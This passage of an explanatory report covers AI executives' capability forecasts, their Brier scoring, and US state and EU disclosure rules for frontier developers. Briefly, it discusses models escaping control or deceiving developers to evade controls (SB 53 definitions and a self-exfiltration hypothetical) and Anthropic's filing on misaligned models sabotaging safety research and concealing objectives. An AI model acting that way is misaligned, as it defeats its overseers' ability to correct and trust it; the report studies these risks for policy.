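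Amodei disagreed. About seven months after making the forecast, he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, Amodei replied that it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood was more concerned about his failure to correct the record clearly than about the forecast itself. It pointed out that part of Anthropic's plan for reducing catastrophic risk depends on people trusting what the company says about AI's capabilities.

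Anthropic's later figures are hard to reconcile. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding product, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of its code, according to Fortune (2026). In June the company's official figure was more than 80% of merged code. Cherny may have been counting differently or speaking loosely. By the official figure, AI was still not writing essentially all of Anthropic's code almost 15 months after Amodei said it might do so within 12 months.

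Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) gave him more credit. The technology blogger had marked the twelve-month anniversary in his calendar, expecting the forecast to look laughable by then, but he conceded that AI might well be generating 90% or more of the code written that day. He offered no measurement, and he added that much of this code would not have existed without AI.

That point makes the percentage a poor measure of automation. Suppose a team of programmers used to write 1,000 lines a week. They still do, but AI now produces another 9,000 lines for small tools that nobody would have bothered to make before. AI writes 90% of the team's code but has taken over none of its old work. Redwood made a similar observation and guessed that having AI write 90% of a company's code would make its engineers less than twice as productive.

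Other executives made forecasts that are harder to check. In April 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that within about a year AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project. Development includes design and testing as well as writing code, so it is unclear what would count as half of it.

### The automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI a deadline of September 2026 for an AI assistant that could do an intern's research work, and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

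Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the assessment itself. OpenAI may have been right, but its own evidence leaves room for doubt.

Much of that evidence concerns how heavily researchers were using AI agents. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends three days on a useless experiment adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in the same time.

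OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded, using another AI system to judge whether they had completed the tasks researchers gave them and excluding cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. Tasks lasting a few days, like those in the definition, would presumably need even more.

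These interventions do not refute OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows for human direction and human interns need supervision too. A critic who expected the system to work alone for days would say OpenAI had missed its target. OpenAI may have met the target by its own definition, but an outsider would have to choose the tasks and judge the results to confirm this.

PostTrainBench, an existing test, gives a rough idea of what an outside check might find. It measures how much an AI system can improve a small language model by training it further. Clark reported that the best systems scored between 25% and 28% in April 2026, while versions trained by researchers at leading companies scored 51%. This result is a reason not to read "research intern" as "researcher", although OpenAI's systems may have improved a good deal by September, and an intern does not need to match the best researchers.

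OpenAI's next, more ambitious target is an automated AI researcher that would advance both AI capabilities and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) while people supervise it.

| Forecast or target | Due | Position in early December 2026 | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Probably missed, even within Anthropic | Redwood Research; Amodei disagreed |
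| Amodei: AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Not reached within Anthropic by June 2026 | Anthropic's official figure |
| Zuckerberg: AI does "maybe half the development" on one project | About April 2026 | Unclear | No agreed measure |
| Altman: research intern | September 2026 | Declared met | OpenAI's own measurements |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Not yet due | Redwood Research's test falls in July 2027 |
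| Altman: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not yet due | No outside test agreed |

Powerful AI looks unlikely to arrive by March 2027. Redwood worked backwards from that date to estimate what Anthropic should expect to see along the way. In its timeline, AI systems would usually complete engineering tasks that take people many months by September 2026, and would automate research engineering almost entirely by December. OpenAI's figures for October, described earlier, show its agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Anthropic may have better unreleased systems, but they would have to be far better to match Redwood's timeline.

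### Scoring a probability

Most of these forecasts did not include a probability, which makes it hard to judge them fairly. A forecaster who gives events a 60% chance should expect four in ten not to happen. Clark, however, said in May 2026 that there was about a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, a frontier model could train its own successor without human help. He said he would give 30% if asked about 2027.

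The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how close such probabilities come to the truth. Let *p* be the probability that the forecaster gave, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is:

(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, and the worst possible forecast has a score of 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score for several forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

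If a model can train its successor by the end of 2028, Clark's 60% will score (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16. If not, it will score (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36. Treating his 30% as the chance by the end of 2027 gives three possible results:

| When a model can first train its successor | Score for 30% by end of 2027 | Score for 60% by end of 2028 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.325 |
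| During 2028 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| Later, or never | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.225 |

Clark would score best if the event he forecast happened in 2028 and worst if it happened sooner, even though people might then credit him with predicting it. If it did not happen by the end of 2028, he would still score slightly better than someone who had answered 50% to both questions, because he rightly doubted that it would happen by 2027.

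The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but announces *q*, the score she should expect is:

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

She cannot change the second term, so she does best by announcing what she believes, which makes the first term zero. If Clark believes the probability is 60%, he should expect to score 0.24 by saying so and 0.33 by exaggerating to 90%. But an executive may care more about attention or investment than about his score.

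Clark's two forecasts are far too few to distinguish skill from luck. Even if his probabilities are right, he should expect an average Brier score of 0.225, barely better than the 0.25 he would get by assigning 50% to both.

The same method gives a rough grade for Amodei's forecast about code. Redwood interpreted "three to six months" as implying about a 65% chance that the forecast would come true within six months. If it failed, as Redwood concluded, the score is about 0.42, considerably worse than 0.25. But Amodei never gave that probability, and he could reasonably object to being graded on someone else's guess.

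Clark's forecast also needs a clearer definition. At one point he describes a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, and at another a frontier model that is able to train one. Axios reported his forecast as a model "fully training its successor". If a company had a model capable of this but decided not to let it try, the forecast might have come true under Clark's wording but not under Axios's. Clark did at least say that if no such system exists by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency.

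### Forecasts from outside the companies

Outside forecasters have often expected slower progress than developers do, but many of the apparent disagreements come from differences in definition.

AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a 2028 forecast for "weakly general" AI from Metaculus, a website where people make and compare forecasts. Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI is only a year or two earlier, but it describes a very different system. To meet Metaculus's definition, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, answer questions about ambiguous sentences and learn to play an old Atari game. A system could do all that without matching Nobel Prize winners in biology, as Anthropic's powerful AI would have to.

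The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a definition closer to Clark's. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI systems that outperform the best human programmers by March 2027 and then automate AI research over the following months. In late 2025, Redwood judged that real progress was somewhat behind the scenario.

Redwood gave powerful AI only about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, and assumed that Anthropic's forecast meant about 50%. Anthropic will score 0.25 either way, while Redwood will score 0.0036 if powerful AI doesn't arrive by then and about 0.88 if it does. Redwood's posts forecast that a leading company would fully automate research engineering by about the start of 2032, but considered it plausible that this would happen before 2029.

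The heads of AI companies also disagree with one another. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. By October 2026 his estimate had fallen to two to three years, according to a report collected by the AI Forecast Ledger. AGI has no agreed definition, so his forecast and OpenAI's target of March 2028 could refer to different capabilities as well as different dates.

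### When the cautious forecasters were too slow

Having no financial stake in rapid progress has not always made outsiders more accurate. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how AI would perform on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected the best system to score about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was about 50%.

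The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in a forecasting tournament it ran in 2022. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal results in July 2025.

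Redwood's argument against Anthropic also relied on a trend that now looks too slow. In late 2025, Redwood extrapolated METR's measurements and expected AI systems to complete 16-hour tasks about half the time by the end of 2026. Clark reported that they had already reached about 12 hours by May, and quoted Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, who thought 100 hours by the end of the year was not unreasonable. Redwood may therefore have underestimated the pace of progress, even if it was right to doubt powerful AI by early 2027.

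Amodei told the CFR that in 2019, when models could barely write a coherent paragraph, he and his colleagues predicted that within five years AI would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. Both happened. He chose which predictions to mention, so this is not a fair sample, but anyone who dismissed this one because it sounded absurd would have been wrong.

The two groups may have erred in opposite directions because they were forecasting different things. Steinhardt's forecasters and the institute's participants underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tests with clear right answers. Developers have expected AI to take over practical work sooner than it has, and that work requires people to check results and deal with unusual cases. If so, a developer's record of forecasting benchmarks better than the experts is only limited evidence that its dates for automating research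 or office work are right.

Developers could make their forecasts easier to assess without giving up the ambitious ones. Redwood suggested that Anthropic publish predictions for the next three to 12 months, such as how much AI will speed up its engineers, with clear criteria for judging them. If Anthropic had done this in March 2025, the government would have had several chances to check whether powerful AI was on schedule before the 50 gigawatts of power were due. Redwood also worried that criticism like its own might persuade executives to stop making specific predictions, and promised to praise those who kept making them.

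## What does the law require developers to disclose?

The three American state laws on frontier AI, in California, New York and Illinois, require developers to explain how they manage the risks of their models and to report serious incidents. None requires them to publish short-term predictions like those Redwood suggested. European rules come closer to requiring forecasts. Most leading developers have signed a code that commits them to estimating when they will have a more dangerous model than any they have now, but they give the estimate to regulators, and the public may never see it.

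### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states while the country had no comprehensive federal framework. The AGORA database of AI laws reproduces the act's text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

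The Act covers anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has started training one they intend to take past that figure. Most duties apply only to large developers, defined as those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reported that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold so far, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

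SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision. The definition doesn't cover mass unemployment or a fall in share prices.

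California law requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. A large developer that published its safety information weeks after release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now break the law.

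Developers may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they have removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years.

A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts someone's life in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Many worrying events would not qualify, and a developer would not necessarily have to report that its model had broken into another company's servers and copied customer records. It would have to report the break-in if, for example, it caused harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, or if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that showed catastrophic risk had materially increased.

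None of these duties requires a forecast. The framework must explain how a developer decides whether a model "has capabilities" that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the release report describes a model that is ready for customers. A company that expects to build a far more dangerous model next spring could keep that to itself without breaking any of these rules.

### Risks from models in internal use

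SB 53 gives officials some information about models the public cannot use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models.

Suppose engineers at a company use an unreleased model to write and run training code, and the safety team concludes there is a small chance that the model will copy itself to outside servers and escape the company's control. The company must include that assessment in its next summary, even if it never intends to sell the model.

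The word "any" leaves a possible gap, because a developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. But a developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use, and the developer can face a penalty for not following that framework. A developer could therefore make infrequent assessments only if its published framework allowed them.

The public will not see developers' summaries of their internal-use assessments, because California has exempted them from its public records law and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but it will not cover these assessments. The legislature reasoned that publishing such information could threaten public safety. That is a fair reason to withhold details of how a model might escape, but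 it is less convincing as a reason to hide that a company thinks an escape is possible.

The arrangement also relies on the office to notice a worrying assessment and act on it. SB 53 gives the office no power to stop a training run or to demand the full assessment behind a summary. A summary also doesn't have to include predictions about the next model. If the safety team expected the model's successor to be much more likely to escape, the developer could leave that out unless it was part of the current model's assessment.

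### False and misleading statements

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement is not exempt.

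A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in annual revenue. In March 2027 its chief executive tells a conference, "Our models can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and I don't expect that to change before 2029." Two weeks earlier, the company's safety team had sent him a report on an unreleased model that gave testers expert-level help with several steps in making a dangerous virus. The team estimated a 60% chance that the next model would help with every step by the end of 2027.

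The first half of his sentence is about catastrophic risk from an existing model, because the definition includes expert-level help with biological weapons. The definition covers development and use as well as release, so it applies even though the model is unreleased. The company might argue that the statement was true, because helping with several steps is not the same as helping someone build a weapon. The attorney general could reply that it was still misleading, because most listeners would have concluded that the company's tests had found nothing alarming.

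The statement must also be materially misleading, and SB 53 does not define "materially". A court would probably ask whether the missing information would have mattered to the people listening. Biosecurity officials would surely have wanted to know about the test results, so the company would struggle to argue that the results were trivial.

The second half is harder to fit within the ban because it is a prediction. The ban covers a developer's "frontier models", and SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold, but the next model does not exist yet. The attorney general could argue that the prediction was also a statement about how the company was managing catastrophic risk, or that "I don't expect" was a false report of what the chief executive believed that day, but either argument could fail.

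If the ban does cover the prediction, the good-faith exception becomes important. The exception would not protect a chief executive who had read the report and believed it, because he was hiding what he thought. If he had not opened the report, he might have been sincere, but reassuring the public about biological weapons without checking was hardly reasonable. If he had read it but disagreed, because a panel of outside biologists had put the chance at 5% and he found their reasoning better, his prediction would probably be exempt, even if the dangerous model arrived in 2027.

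This exception is sensible because companies would stop making forecasts if they were liable whenever one turned out wrong. It protects honest forecasters who have looked at the evidence, and it gives developers a reason to record why they believed their forecasts.

The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, which is 0.05% of this company's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for it. If the company's revenue were below $500 million, the ban would still apply, but SB 53 would impose no penalty for breaking it.

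The chief executive could have avoided the problem by not mentioning biological weapons, since the ban covers only statements. Justice Mosk's approach in *Tarasoff* would have rewarded silence in the same way. The ban also covers exaggeration. A developer that claimed its model could shut down every hospital in the country, knowing it could not, would be making a false statement about catastrophic risk even if it was trying to impress investors.

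Most of the forecasts discussed earlier fall outside the ban. Amodei's warning about botnets described harm of the kind and scale the ban covers, but it was about AI agents in general, not Anthropic's models specifically. Predictions that AI will write most code or match Nobel Prize winners are not about catastrophic risk. Other laws apply to some of these statements, including securities law when a company is selling shares.

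### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 after negotiating changes, then signed an amendment with those changes in March 2026. The amendment replaced the original text with language close to that of California's law. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ban on misleading statements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use or build products on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

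The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs from California's law mostly by giving officials more information or more control. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. Large developers must also send this office summaries of internal-use risk every quarter, unless it agrees to a different schedule. Unlike California's office, it has express permission to share the summaries with other government bodies. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

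New York's office may also consider requiring additional reports or publications that would promote safety and transparency. The Act's examples, which are not exhaustive, include information about what happens after an incident but not forecasts. The office could try to require large developers to report when they expect to reach their own danger thresholds. A developer would probably object that such a large new duty should come from the legislature.

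Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which passed the state House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers do not need a framework or an audit until 2028.

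Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, and a summary of the findings within 30 days.

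The auditor must check compliance with the whole section of the law that requires the audit, and that section also bans misleading statements. On that wording, the auditor could compare a chief executive's reassurances with the company's internal test results. Otherwise, an attorney general would need a leak or an investigation to discover a contradiction like the one in the biological weapons example. The audit does not test whether a developer's predictions are accurate.

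Crowell & Moring explains in its briefing that the three states' laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice includes every major developer. Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in its briefing on Illinois that the three laws have created a de facto national standard.

### The European Union's timeline estimates

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the European market, wherever the companies are based. It places extra duties on companies whose models pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that arises from the most capable models. A model is classed as posing systemic risk by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

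The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. This is a modest duty to forecast. Companies reserve computing power long before training ends, so they usually know in advance that a model will pass the threshold. But the notification concerns the size of the training run, which is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

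The Act also requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest forecasting duty in any of these regimes. Each company that signs must define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company's safety framework must include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached.

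For example, a company might use three tiers for cyberattacks. Tier 1 models can help with known methods of attack, tier 2 models can find and exploit new flaws in ordinary software, and tier 3 models can break into well-defended networks without human help. If its best model is in tier 2, the company must estimate when it will have one in tier 3. It might give a 20% chance of having one by June 2027 and a 60% chance by the end of that year. It must also justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

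The estimate covers any model the company will "have", so an unreleased model counts. The company can give a range of dates instead of probabilities, and it can draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other developers. It must keep the framework up to date and reassess it at least once a year after releasing a model. If its expectations changed substantially, the company could not leave the old estimate in place. This requirement meets part of the moral duty to correct forecasts that others rely on.

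The Code also requires a company, before releasing a model, to describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including by using other AI systems, and how its more advanced models may differ from current ones. Its description of the model must cover any expected use in developing or testing other models. These provisions come closer to covering AI research automation than anything in the state laws.

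Companies that have signed the Code must also act on some forecasts. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must take measures before going ahead. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the regulator's scrutiny.

The timeline estimates have several weaknesses. A company could set its next tier very high and truthfully report that it did not expect to reach that tier for years. A range such as "2027 to 2035" would tell officials little. The estimates also cover only dangerous capabilities, so a company need not predict when its models will replace office workers or cure diseases. Samwald and colleagues added that officials should treat information about future developments as subject to change. A company does not break the Code merely by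 making an estimate that proves wrong.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, is entitled to an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of its completion, and must keep it confidential. The public has no such right. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies commit to publishing summarised versions of their frameworks only "as necessary", so a company could publish its tiers and leave out the dates.

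The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the EU's AI code. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the timeline estimates. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). It is still not on the Commission's list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

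Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies which do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. Since the Act does not mention timeline estimates, Meta, which has not signed, may be able to comply without producing any. For companies that have signed, the Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code, but following it isn't conclusive proof that they have complied with the Act.

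The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Illinois and New York could fine the same company $3 million for a repeated violation.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | European Union: AI Act and Code |
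|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Public sees | Safety framework; risk summaries at release | Same | Same, plus a redacted annual audit | Summaries, "as necessary" |
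| Officials see | Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | Same | Same | Full framework; model report before release |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Forecasts of capability | Not required | Not required, though the office can add reporting rules | Not required | Timeline estimates from companies that sign the Code |

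The American and European rules overlap enough for a single framework to serve both. METR (2025) drafted a sample that combines the Code's requirements with those of SB 53. No law requires developers to publish their timeline estimates, but a developer selling models in Europe and California could include them, with little extra work, in the framework that California already requires.

### The First Amendment objection

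A US law requiring developers to publish their forecasts would face a constitutional problem. The First Amendment protects people and companies from having to express views the government has chosen. Courts are usually suspicious of laws that compel speech on a particular subject. Under their strictest test, the government must show that such a law serves a compelling purpose and interferes with speech no more than necessary.

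Critics of mandatory risk disclosure can point to two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court held that the state probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court reasoned that this requirement forced companies to form and express opinions about a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

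A developer could make a similar argument about catastrophic risk. Experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control, and some think the idea is absurd. A law that required every developer to publish the probability of such an event would force sceptical companies into a debate on terms they reject, because even a probability of zero would be an opinion on a question they might prefer to ignore.

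Governments can reply that they have long required businesses to disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to mention those costs. It applied a much gentler test, under which a government can require factual and uncontroversial information about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. Courts have since accepted some other purposes, such as informing shoppers where their meat comes from.

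This argument works well for much of SB 53. A model's release date, the involvement of outside testers, the time of an incident and test results are all facts, although people may disagree about what the results show. An assessment of catastrophic risk includes more judgement, so it is more vulnerable to challenge. California has reduced the problem by letting developers choose their own thresholds and methods, so they don't have to adopt the state's view of how dangerous AI is.

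Governments can also distinguish dangerous products from controversial speech. The 2024 cases were about material that companies let people read or watch, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape control. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling purpose, and few people regard it as censorship when drug companies and nuclear operators have to submit risk assessments. Critics can answer that the government could test the models itself, which would interfere less with speech. But officials can't test a model they don't know about, and forecasts concern models that nobody can test yet.

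A duty to report forecasts confidentially to the government would be easier to defend than a duty to publish them, but a court might still strike it down. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the federal appeals court in Washington saw little danger of compelled public speech where an investment manager had to report its holdings only to the regulator. But in *NetChoice*, the court treated companies' assessments as compelled speech even though the companies had to show them only to the state's attorney general.

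The ban on misleading statements raises a different issue, because it restricts speech instead of compelling it. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, so false statements have some constitutional protection. That protection does not cover misleading advertisements, and a state could easily punish a false safety claim on a product page. An executive's essay about the future of humanity would be harder to classify as advertising. The good-faith exception makes the ban easier to defend in such cases, because it exempts honest and reasonable opinions.

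A legislature could reduce the constitutional risk by requiring developers to disclose only forecasts they already have. *NetChoice* was partly about forcing companies to create opinions they would not otherwise have written down. OpenAI announced its 2028 target voluntarily, and companies that sign the European Code already have to produce timeline estimates. Requiring them to send existing documents to an American agency would burden them less, but it would reward companies that avoided making forecasts.

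### What a federal law could change

Congress could pre-empt, or override, these state laws with a national one. SB 53 explicitly does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, so how much of it stayed in force would depend largely on how Congress worded the new law.

Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. If the rule were a minimum, New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines. If Congress instead barred states from regulating the disclosure of catastrophic risk, those deadlines would disappear, along with Illinois' audits and the summaries of internal-use risk. Such a law could still leave the public better informed, but only if its requirements were stronger than the ones it removed.

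A federal standard could also coexist with the state laws. California and New York let their offices accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own reporting rules. Illinois has a similar provision for its whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits.

Supporters of a single national law argue that catastrophic risks cross state borders and that federal agencies have help from the intelligence services in judging them. Companies would also have only one set of forms and deadlines. Supporters of the state laws fear that Congress would remove existing protections and put little in their place. Governor Pritzker, quoted in the Springfield Business Journal, said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

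Congress had already considered pre-empting state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

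Anthropic proposed a transparency framework in July 2025, before California passed SB 53. It would cover only the largest developers, for example those with annual revenue of about $100 million or annual spending on research and equipment of about $1 billion. They would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model, and lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic said federal, state or international authorities could adopt the proposal, so it did not depend on pre-empting state laws. SB 53 now requires most of what Anthropic proposed, but the proposal's spending threshold could also cover a well-funded laboratory that had not yet earned much revenue. Like SB 53, the proposal focused on models and safeguards and did not require companies to publish forecasts.

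Proposals for a national law in 2026 included the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives, a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, and a draft bill from Anthropic. H.R. 9925 is still pending after the November elections, but it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it lapses, a member of the new Congress would have to reintroduce it. Cantwell's framework and Anthropic's draft have no legal force until a member introduces them as bills and Congress passes them.

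Congress could extend any of these proposals to forecasts by borrowing the Code's timeline estimate. Large developers would tell a federal agency when they expected to pass their next danger threshold and update the estimate if it changed. The agency could publish a combined forecast without identifying the companies. Voters would know roughly when the industry expected more dangerous models, and no company would have to reveal its plans to rivals.

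## What must a developer tell investors?

A company that offers shares to the American public for the first time must publish a registration statement describing its business, its finances and the risks of buying its shares. Anyone can read it, whereas state laws let officials keep developers' internal risk summaries confidential. Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October 2026, so people can compare what it tells investors with what it tells everyone else.

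Anthropic has since completed the offering. It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion.

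### What Anthropic wrote

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which also develops frontier AI, used 38 pages for them when it went public in June.

Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quoted Anthropic's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around them. Anthropic also said its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, and that it expected future models to do the same.

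Anthropic was more specific about automating its own research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the company as saying that its models were doing more of its research, "including our safety research". If those models were misaligned, they could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of their successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic added that AI might advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Its models had also become better at concealing their objectives, so the company might become less able to measure how well aligned they were.

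The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quoted Anthropic's warning that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". If the company can miss an ability in a finished model, outsiders should be cautious about its predictions for models it has yet to train.

In his newsletter, thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the passages on slowing down as saying that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would pace development only if the whole industry did. He also read the company as saying that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. These are a critic's paraphrases of a long document and may be blunter than the original.

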